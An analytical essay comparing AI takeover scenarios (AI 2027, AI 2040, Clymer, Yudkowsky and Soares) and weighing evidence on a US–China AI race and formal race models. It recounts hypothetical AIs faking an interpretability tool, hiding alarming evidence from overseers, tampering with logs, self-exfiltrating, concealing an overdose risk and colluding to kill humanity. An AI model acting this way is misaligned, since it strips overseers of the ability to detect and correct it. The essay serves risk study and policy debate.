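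### Agent-5 and the refused pause

Agent-4 now has to solve its own alignment problem, which is how to make Agent-5 serve it. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with full access. Agent-4 has conflicting drives and is unsure what it ultimately wants, so it gives Agent-5 the simpler goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

In AI 2027, people fail to align AI and an AI then succeeds, which may seem convenient. Lifland accepts that if the problem is hard for people, it is probably hard for AI as well. But he told AXRP that Agent-4 might put at least 1,000 times as much effort into it, and that an AI may find it easier to pass on goals it already has than people find it to give an AI new ones. These are also judgements, and this step in the scenario doesn't depend on a race. Lifland thinks Agent-4 would have a much better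 reason to escape if it could not pass on its goals.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. The older models that monitor it are either too weak to understand it or, in Agent-4's case, on its side. Agent-5 builds a tool that seems to read an AI's thoughts. The tool passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also learns what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee and makes sure that it never appears.

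AI 2027 says its plot does not require superhuman persuasion. It would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because Agent-5 is extremely useful and many important people already want to believe it is safe. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom so that it can help beat China, but a company might do much the same to increase its profits.

DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to carry on.

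A month earlier, the argument against slowing down was that America's lead was too small. The lead has since grown, and its size is now the argument for continuing, so a narrow lead alone can't explain the decision. The Americans want to win, and they find a reason to continue whether they are narrowly or comfortably ahead. The team offers no model of this choice either, though it is one of the most important in the story, because the Americans can no longer use the excuse that the other side would never have stopped.

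### The bargain between the AIs

By the end of December, Agent-5 is superintelligent and advising senior officials. It could probably attempt a coup, but people might still switch it off, so it waits and gathers influence. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. China's AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same case to Beijing about America. Commanders who had been reluctant to take people out of military decisions give Agent-5 a larger role. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI runs the factories with few restrictions, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. An appendix to AI 2027 explains the estimate of how fast a robot economy could grow.

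The race speeds up this transfer of power, but by the team's account, people have probably lost control before the military build-up begins. Agent-5 still needs factories and robots that can operate without human help. It could also have obtained them more slowly through ordinary economic growth, by offering investors huge profits.

Only DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. If it were loyal to China, it would have good reason to warn the Chinese government, but it is also misaligned. Although its goals differ from Agent-5's, the two AIs agree to support each other against humanity.

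In 2029 the two misaligned AIs propose a peace treaty under which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. Both governments believe it will serve their people, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. The treaty ends the race between the countries but doesn't reduce the danger, because misalignment is now enough for a takeover, provided that both AIs are misaligned and can cooperate. Asked on the AXRP podcast about a world with several leading companies, Lifland said that misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, but that it would depend on how similar their goals were.

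Consensus-1 spends several months expanding its factories around the remaining human areas. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By then it already controls the economy and the armed forces, so the takeover does not depend on the killing. The team was less sure about this part of the scenario. When they wrote it, many members put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 50%, and Lifland now puts it lower. He thinks such an AI would need very few resources to keep people alive and might care about them just enough to do so.

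## How other published scenarios tell the story

The catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on all six causal links. Other scenarios end in catastrophe with fewer links, or with a race that plays a different role. Some are older than *AI 2027*, and several later ones revise it.

### Scenarios from 2023 to 2025

Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, imagines a world where people test AI systems and respond to problems, but have prepared little for misalignment. Early systems misbehave in obvious ways. For example, an AI told to make money exploits security flaws to steal from other people's bank accounts. Developers penalise such behaviour whenever they catch it, and it seems to stop. But this training rewards an AI for not getting caught as well as for being honest, and developers cannot easily tell which it has learned. Companies keep deploying more capable systems,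 and the AIs defeat humanity once they are collectively able to.

The developers in this story think they have fixed the problem, so nobody knowingly overrides a warning. Competition makes them hurry, though the prospect of profit alone might do the same. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky gives humanity a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats the race as a reason to build faster and more securely. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects automated AI research to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He fears that China will steal the key algorithms and models from poorly guarded American companies, and wants the United States to protect them and extend its lead, eventually through a government project. He agrees that a narrow lead is bad for safety,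 because a country only a month or two ahead wouldn't have time to stop and work on alignment, while one a year or two ahead could use part of its lead to do so. This plan works only if hurrying lengthens the lead. If China hurries in response, both countries may reach advanced AI sooner with the same gap between them.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) came out shortly before *AI 2027* and begins similarly. A company called OpenEye builds a model, U3, whose reasoning people cannot read. U3 hides its goals, gains control of the company's computers and spreads beyond them. It then provokes a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons, leaving a few survivors in its care. The rivalry between the two countries helps U3 after it has escaped, since hostile countries are easier to push into a war.

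Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expects a messier catastrophe. In his *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), companies and governments race, alignment is neither solved nor plainly failing, and institutions are unprepared. The result could be a war, a human seizure of power or an AI takeover, and fairly small events might decide which. The scenario doesn't depend on one committee making one bad decision, but it allows so many endings that it is harder to say what evidence would count against it.

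Competition plays a much smaller part in the story of Sable, an AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic runs Sable on a vast number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable uses some of that time to work out how to keep its own goals through further training. It later copies itself out of the company, raises money, recruits human helpers and releases a virus that gives people cancer. People then give AI even more computing power to search for treatments, and Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and kills everyone.

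Galvanic has competitors, but the plot hardly depends on them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods, so a few more months would not have saved Galvanic. In their view, rivalry matters mainly because it makes stopping harder for everyone.

*The future of AI* is a set of five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published in 2025 to help officials test their policies. Each scenario has two endings, and the scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems.

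In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress slows and talk of an AI arms race has largely faded by late 2026. In its worse ending, a company then makes a breakthrough, and four months later a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download. Outsiders remove the model's safeguards within weeks. Criminals use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments, while major powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. AI progress did not level off by late 2026, but this route to disaster hardly depends on the date. It requires neither a race to superintelligence nor a misaligned AI, although the damage falls far short of an AI takeover.

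In "Big AI", another of the five, the danger comes from too little competition, and the scenario ends with a handful of companies becoming too powerful for governments to challenge.

### Three American companies a month apart

By early 2026, OpenBrain's dominance over other American companies in *AI 2027* looked dated. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each a month behind OpenBrain. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* OpenBrain shuts it down without a struggle. Kokotajlo admits that the lack of a struggle was a flaw.

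The new scenario keeps the old dates to make the effects of these two changes easier to see. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the government more competent and AI persuasion more important, so the comparison does not fully isolate those effects.

The close race leads companies to release their best agents early, partly to raise money for more computing power. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicines. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. According to its logs, the model had identified that an overdose was possible and did not tell the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Congress authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

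In this case competition causes an accident that makes people more careful. The author thinks early release probably reduces the risk of losing control, because it alerts the public to what AI can do. The author also expects a closer race to push companies towards less safety work, but gave this effect little weight because OpenBrain was already devoting only 3% of its computing power to alignment in *AI 2027*, which left little to cut. The scenario is therefore weak evidence on whether a one-month lead is worse for safety than a six-month lead.

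More companies also means more variety among AI systems. Suppose three companies each have an independent 30% chance of aligning their AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 66%, compared with 30% for a single company, but the chance that at least one fails is about 97%. Whether variety helps depends on whether an aligned AI can contain a misaligned one, which the author considers uncertain. An aligned AI benefits from the truth and human support, while a misaligned AI can break laws and cause harm without asking permission.

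Agent-4 suspects that OpenBrain will catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy secretly allies with DeepCent's own misaligned model. When the safety team's memo leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and points to suspicious behaviour by Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

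In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes to continue on similarly inconclusive evidence. The President in this scenario faces a public already angry about unemployment and the hospital deaths, and can still use Elara-3, whereas a country with only one leading model would give up more by switching it off.

The shutdown comes too late to contain Agent-4, which copies itself out of DeepCent, posts itself online and offers dozens of governments protection from American domination. The United States offers other countries a share of its computing power if they let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4, and promises to open its own in return. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start using Agent-4. The race now prevents recovery because these governments fear American power more than they fear an AI that America has rejected.

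Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally think they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they bargain with Elara-3. The two misaligned AIs get three-quarters of outer space, and Elara-3 keeps the rest for the United States and its allies. A public treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. Humanity survives but permanently loses most of its possible future.

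The author thought a breakdown into world war was also plausible but chose the deal largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the events a little too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar things often happen in the team's exercises.

### AI 2040's race, slowdown and sabotage

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, mainly recommends a verified slowdown, Plan A. It also sketches what might happen if an American president chose differently in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes these alternatives in detail. They start later than the events of *AI 2027*, with AI research becoming fully automated in 2030 by default. That date reflects what project lead Thomas Larsen expected when the project began.

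**Plan D is a race at nearly full speed.** The President promises light regulation, and companies automate their research as fast as they can. In early 2030, AI makes software research five times as fast as it is today. A year later, research is 10,000 times as fast and AI is superintelligent. For what happens next, the scenario refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

**In Plan C, the companies use their lead over China for safety.** The President promises strong regulation and talks for a year with companies, China and other governments, but the talks fail. Just before full automation, the leading company reluctantly pauses. Its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the President that they can put 20% of their computing power into safety research and still move faster than China, and the intelligence explosion resumes.

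Plan C is close to what Aschenbrenner hoped a leader would do with its advantage. It gives safety several times the share that OpenBrain gives it in *AI 2027*, but the team still calls it a bad plan. They think a few months is too little time, and they expect the safety researchers to be too few, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. They refer readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of the story, in which people avoid a takeover but a small group ends up with enormous power.

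**Plan B adds a sabotage campaign.** The United States merges its leading AI projects under the President. It offers AI to countries that join its coalition and treats the others as adversaries. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and each side escalates because it fears the other will win the AI race. By 2031, advisers are urging the President to choose between handing control to AI and moving closer to war. If done well, this plan might gain more time than Plan C, but the team worries that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

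In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives one reason why negotiations fail in all three stories: the United States won't let China verify American compliance with a deal. In *AI 2027*, the President instead refuses a pause because America is winning. The new explanation is more specific, and it implies that a way to check data centres without exposing their secrets might save the talks.

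It also conflicts with the three-company scenario, in which the United States offers to open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Agent-4 is loose by then, which might make the US government more willing to accept inspections. Even so, the same organisation published opposite assumptions about American inspections within a year, and each scenario's outcome depends heavily on which assumption is right.

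These alternatives are much less developed than *AI 2027*. A member of the AI Futures Project said in a discussion of the release that they are less detailed and deliberately end ambiguously.

*A 2032 takeoff story* is another variation on Plan C. In its fast branch, the American leader decides how quickly to proceed while the government knows little about what is happening. A new kind of algorithm takes AI to superintelligence within months, and the United States wins the race but eventually loses control. In the other branch, China wins and keeps control. The author attributes this difference to the speed of progress and doesn't think China is any more likely to prevent a takeover.

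### Which links the scenarios share

The table compares the scenarios link by link. The first comparison column covers both the belief that a rival is close and how that belief affects safety. Some entries are judgements, especially those about whether more time would have helped.

| Scenario | Effect of the race | Warning signs | Government | Threats or sabotage | Would more time help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
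| *AI 2027*, race ending | Leader won't give up two months | Committee overrides them | Shares the fear of China | Fail to stop the race | Yes |
| Karnofsky | Companies hurry to deploy | Developers fix the symptoms | Minor role | Minor role | Probably |
| Aschenbrenner | A narrow lead leaves no time for safety | Minor role | Secures and extends the lead | Theft is the main worry | Yes, for a leader well ahead |
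| Clymer | Helps the AI start a war | AI hides its goals | Fails to stop the AI | AI provokes a war | Unclear |
| Hobbhahn | Raises tension everywhere | Ambiguous | Unprepared | Could lead to war | Probably |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | In the background | Developers miss the danger | Minor role | Minor role | Not a few months |
| Centre for Future Generations, worse "Plateau" ending | Little, as the race has faded | Few heed warnings about misuse | Acts late | Governments tolerate attacks on rivals | Perhaps, to improve defences |
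| Three American companies | Early release, then a route for escape | President acts on them | Restores caution too late | Lead to a treaty | Unclear |
| Plan D | Companies race at nearly full speed | As in *AI 2027* | Regulates lightly | Fail to stop the race | Yes |
| Plan C | Rivals cut a pause short | Too little time to resolve them | Refuses Chinese inspections | Minor role | Yes, but months are too few |
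| Plan B | Pushes both sides towards conflict | Minor role | Runs the project | Escalate towards war | Yes, if war doesn't come first |

Nearly every scenario includes a close rival, and most writers expect competition to leave less time for safety. In most of the takeover stories, people also have trouble telling whether the AI is misaligned. But leaders rarely look at evidence against a particular model and vote to keep using it, as they do in *AI 2027*. More often they miss the evidence, misread it or believe they have solved the problem. Better detection would help in those cases, but the committee in *AI 2027* also needs a reason to act on the evidence it has already seen.

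The role of governments varies much more. Depending on the scenario, they know too little, share the companies' fears, make the race worse or, in the three-company scenario, do roughly the right thing too late. Threats push events towards war in Plan B and towards a treaty in the three-company scenario. The writers disagree most about whether more time would prevent a takeover, because the answer depends on how hard they think alignment is.

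The clearest examples of disaster without a race are the worse ending of "Plateau" and the ending of "Big AI" in which companies overpower governments, though neither is an AI takeover. Sable's takeover requires a company willing to build Sable, but not a close rival. Karnofsky's story would probably also work with a single company that wanted to make money. In these cases, ending the race would remove some pressure, but disaster could still happen in much the same way.

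Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an overview of how AI could go badly wrong, begins with catastrophic misuse. Its author worries that measures to reduce competition between AI companies could leave a small, unelected group in control. Most of the takeover stories give this danger less attention than the risk of rushing AI development.

### Shared authors and reviewers

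Agreement among these scenarios is weaker evidence than it would be if their authors had worked independently. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean worked on both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander wrote parts of both, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, although he isn't listed as an author of *AI 2040*. The three-company scenario has a different author, but Lifland and Kokotajlo were heavily involved in choosing its events. Ryan Greenblatt commented on it and then co-wrote *AI 2040*. Greenblatt (2025) had already sorted possible responses into Plans A to E, with Plan C relying on a leading company being two to nine months ahead.

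Plans C and D overlap with *AI 2027* even more directly. Both refer readers to it for their endings, so they can't provide separate support for the links in those endings. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are both former OpenAI researchers, so even scenarios from different organisations may draw on some of the same experiences and conversations.

Disagreements within the group may be more informative. The *AI 2040* team broadly accepts the same story for Plan C, but its members' estimates of the chance that it ends in a takeover range from about 20% to about 70%. The team member who wrote the three-company scenario is more optimistic about alignment than the rest, which is part of why Elaris succeeds and humanity has an aligned AI to bargain on its behalf.

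## The evidence for a US–China race to superintelligence

People who speak of a US–China race to superintelligence often combine three claims: that the two states compete in AI, that both aim to build superintelligence, and that each would accept a high risk of losing control of it to be first. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a state can compete over chips and weapons for decades without trying to build superintelligence, or try to build it but stop whenever a safety test fails.

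### Competition and the size of the gap

The United States and China plainly compete over AI. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind".

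That guess is about chips. The scenarios depend on China's share of the world's AI computing power and on how many months Chinese models trail, and the guess gives neither. A country could be years behind in chips but only months behind in models if it rented computers abroad, copied published methods or stole a model, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*. Bessent was also defending the restrictions, so he had a reason to make them sound effective.

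The fact that China has placed few orders for American chips may be better evidence of what it wants. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within two years would presumably buy every good chip it could get. China's behaviour looks more like that of a government expecting a long competition, which might forgo American chips for a while so that its own chipmakers had customers. Distrust of American hardware could also explain the lack of orders.

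Even a well-informed government could misjudge the gap. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong.

### Whether both states want superintelligence

Some American statements describe a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues conclude that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing sales of the H200. November's restrictions were a step towards racing, though they still allowed H200 sales.

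The word "superintelligence" has become poor evidence of anyone's aims, because an official who praises it may mean only better chatbots. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The American government therefore calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi did not go into what superintelligence meant when they discussed it in November.

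Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and looser control of technology today than in the nuclear arms race. One small piece of contrary evidence, which the paper cites in a footnote, is an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

 

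Public conduct is limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme would also avoid boasting about it. Still, the Chinese project in *AI 2027* merges the research of the country's AI companies and builds a huge data centre, and other governments would probably notice a project that large.

### Whether either would gamble on losing control

There is much less evidence that either government would knowingly accept a high risk of losing control. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a risk of 10% or more. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Their prediction is based on an analogy and doesn't show that any government has made such a choice.

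A leader might also race because they think the risk is negligible. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control. Racing because the risk seems negligible would be as dangerous as knowingly gambling. But strong evidence of misalignment might change the mind of a leader who doubts the risk, while one who has already accepted it would need some assurance about the rival.

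The best evidence that belief in a rival affects safety policy comes from arguments about regulation. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration already cites the danger of losing ground to competitors to oppose AI regulation. But opposing regulation is a much less extreme step than continuing to use a model suspected of misalignment.

### The case for trying to stay ahead

Supporters of racing do not need to show that China is racing today. Once AI does AI research, a two-month gap can amount to years of progress, so a government that waits for proof that China is racing may get it too late. China could change its mind quickly, and public restraint would not rule out a secret programme. Coming second might also be irreversible. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could allow a totalitarian government to stay in power indefinitely, and wants the United States to use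 its lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The political scientist Graham Allison, who expects AI to be central to the fiercest great-power rivalry in history, thinks the United States can win.

Rendall and colleagues object mainly to what the plan assumes will happen after the United States gets ahead. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and then either accept American terms or lose its government without inflicting losses Americans couldn't bear. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator in the United States. The plan also requires a government that cares about safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

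These objections don't refute the point about short warning, but short warning is a better reason to protect a lead than to speed up development. Guarding models against theft and limiting chip exports can slow a rival without bringing American superintelligence closer, so these measures need not take time away from alignment. They do make diplomacy harder. A 2026 China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports, and called for cooperation to come first and competition to stay within limits.

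### How talk of a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues mainly warn that an American sprint could push China into a race it has not yet joined. They describe three dangers of such a race. The United States might lose. The race might also lead to war, because AI shortens the time for decisions, and two governments that cannot measure each other's strength might both expect to win. A government might also be quicker to fire in a crisis if it feared, even wrongly, that a rival could destroy its nuclear weapons. Finally, both sides might lose control of AI, in which case neither would win.

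In a 2023 essay for *Time*, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace similarly objects that calling the situation a race assumes that being ahead means winning. If the first superintelligence is misaligned, the leader may just be the first to lose control.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies how people talk about AI competition, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examines technology companies as power brokers in this debate. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the industry. In August 2026, for instance, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare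 the lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

American companies have an interest in making this claim, so their repeating it adds little to the evidence about China. The claim may still be true, and some of the people making it probably believe it. The companies' interests also differ. Restricting China's access to chips helps firms that sell models, because it holds back their Chinese competitors, but firms that sell chips lose customers.

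A consultant paid by the AI Futures Project to criticise drafts of *AI 2040* argued in July 2026 that domestic politics would make both governments cautious well before superintelligence. Republicans remember a decade of what they regard as censorship by social media companies and fear the same from AI, while Democrats distrust the power of technology billionaires. China's leaders care a great deal about stability, and although AI can help them with surveillance and censorship, it could also help ordinary people express discontent. The consultant expected these worries to outweigh fear of a foreign rival, as domestic issues often had during the Cold War. The consultant also warned that *AI 2040* and others concerned with AI safety might make trust look naive and help bring about a race by treating it as the default.

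The Cold War is an awkward example for this argument because domestic conflict did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building enormous nuclear arsenals. The Vietnam War, which the consultant lists among the domestic troubles, was partly a product of their rivalry. Domestic pressure may also focus on what voters notice, such as lost jobs and censorship, while the most dangerous decisions in *AI 2027* concern a model that OpenBrain uses internally.

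The consultant suspected that the *AI 2040* team gave these points too little weight because it expected superintelligence so soon, and accused the team of accepting a sudden jump in AI capabilities too uncritically. A team member sympathized with the criticisms in general but rejected that charge, citing a record of public forecasts going back to 2021 and noting that AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth had both exceeded the predictions in *AI 2027*. The team member also argued that companies' internal use of AI to speed up AI research is already a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

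This reply does not directly answer the argument about domestic politics, but the pace of progress affects how strong that argument is. If AI gains power over 10 or 20 years, as the consultant expects, voters and party officials will have many chances to object, but they may have none if most of the change happens within one year.

### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Beijing they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's commerce ministry announced that officials held the first of these talks during trade consultations in September (Global Times, 2026, *China,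 US hold first dialogue on AI*).

During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) matches the American one on both points.

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

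Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people involved in the negotiations, suggested three subjects for the November round. The two sides could agree on how to grade AI risks, including which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side doesn't. And they could bring more countries into the discussion. Agreed grades would help in a situation like the one in *AI 2027*, because the two governments would already have settled what kind of evidence calls for action.

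Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York in early November. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents, but they made no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging test methods is close to what Rendall and colleagues recommend. No state benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States likewise gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

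Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump also said that they would work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). But at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due in November. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the article, wanted the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system.

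None of these agreements limits how fast either country builds AI. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would help prevent an accidental war, but in *AI 2027* people have probably lost control before AI gets a large military role. The talks are only weak evidence that there is no race, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept talking through much of their arms race. But they are some evidence against the claim that the two governments cannot cooperate on AI at all.

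### Why a mistaken belief is enough

The leader in a race decides whether to pause based on how far behind it believes its rival is. Suppose OpenBrain's committee has a report that DeepCent is two months behind, when the gap is actually twelve. OpenBrain could pause for three months and stay ahead, but the members vote against it because they think they would lose the lead. They are unlikely to discover the mistake, because they never pause and see whether DeepCent catches up.

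A mistake about the rival's intentions can do the same damage. In the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so its beliefs about the rival make no difference. Those beliefs matter if racing is dangerous even when the other side holds back. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A side that races while the other holds back gets only 2.5, because it might lose control of its AI. Each side would then prefer to hold back if it were sure that the other would too.

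Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will race. Holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2.5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so racing is better whenever *p* is above 20%. A government that is 75% confident that its rival will hold back would therefore race, even if the rival had no intention of racing. The rival would see this, raise its own estimate and start racing too, which would make the first government's suspicion appear correct.

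Better information could break this cycle. The former American officials in Chow's article argue that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight should make restraint easier if China is far behind or has no plan to sprint, but it could lead the United States to hurry if China is only weeks behind.

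## Formal models of how a narrow lead affects safety

A company that believes a rival is close could work longer hours, buy more chips or do less safety work. Researchers have built mathematical models of technology races to find out when doing less safety work is the best choice. The models leave out nearly everything about real companies, but they make it easier to see which assumptions must hold for that to be the best choice.

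### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

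A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The rival's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about that much to the rival. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the rival values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

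*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.1, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Safety at which the rival would overtake | Rival's payoff either way | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
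| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |

The lead and the safety level are on the same scale, so a rival could erase a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of all possible precautions. If complete precautions took 20 months, a lead of 0.1 would be two months, like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would spend four months on safety. It can spend more time than its lead because the rival also prefers some precautions to none. To take the full 20 months, it would need a ten-month lead.

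The derivation uses the rival's enmity but not the leader's. Even a leader that did not care who won would choose the same safety level, since the rival could win only by being less careful. In this model, a leader gains time for safety by making the rival less afraid of losing, while reducing its own hostility has no direct effect.

The disaster percentages depend on the assumptions that an AI built without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that each extra unit of precaution removes the same amount of risk, so they are not forecasts. If alignment turned out to be easy, a leader could skip most of its safety work and still be fairly safe.

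### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum. Raising the maximum always lowers the risk, because skill then matters more to the result than skimping on precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

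A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. A risky team can then win only if both teams are weak, which is unlikely. When capabilities are public, two highly capable teams will also take large risks if they are close in capability. In this model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, than to have private or public knowledge. If enmity between teams is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

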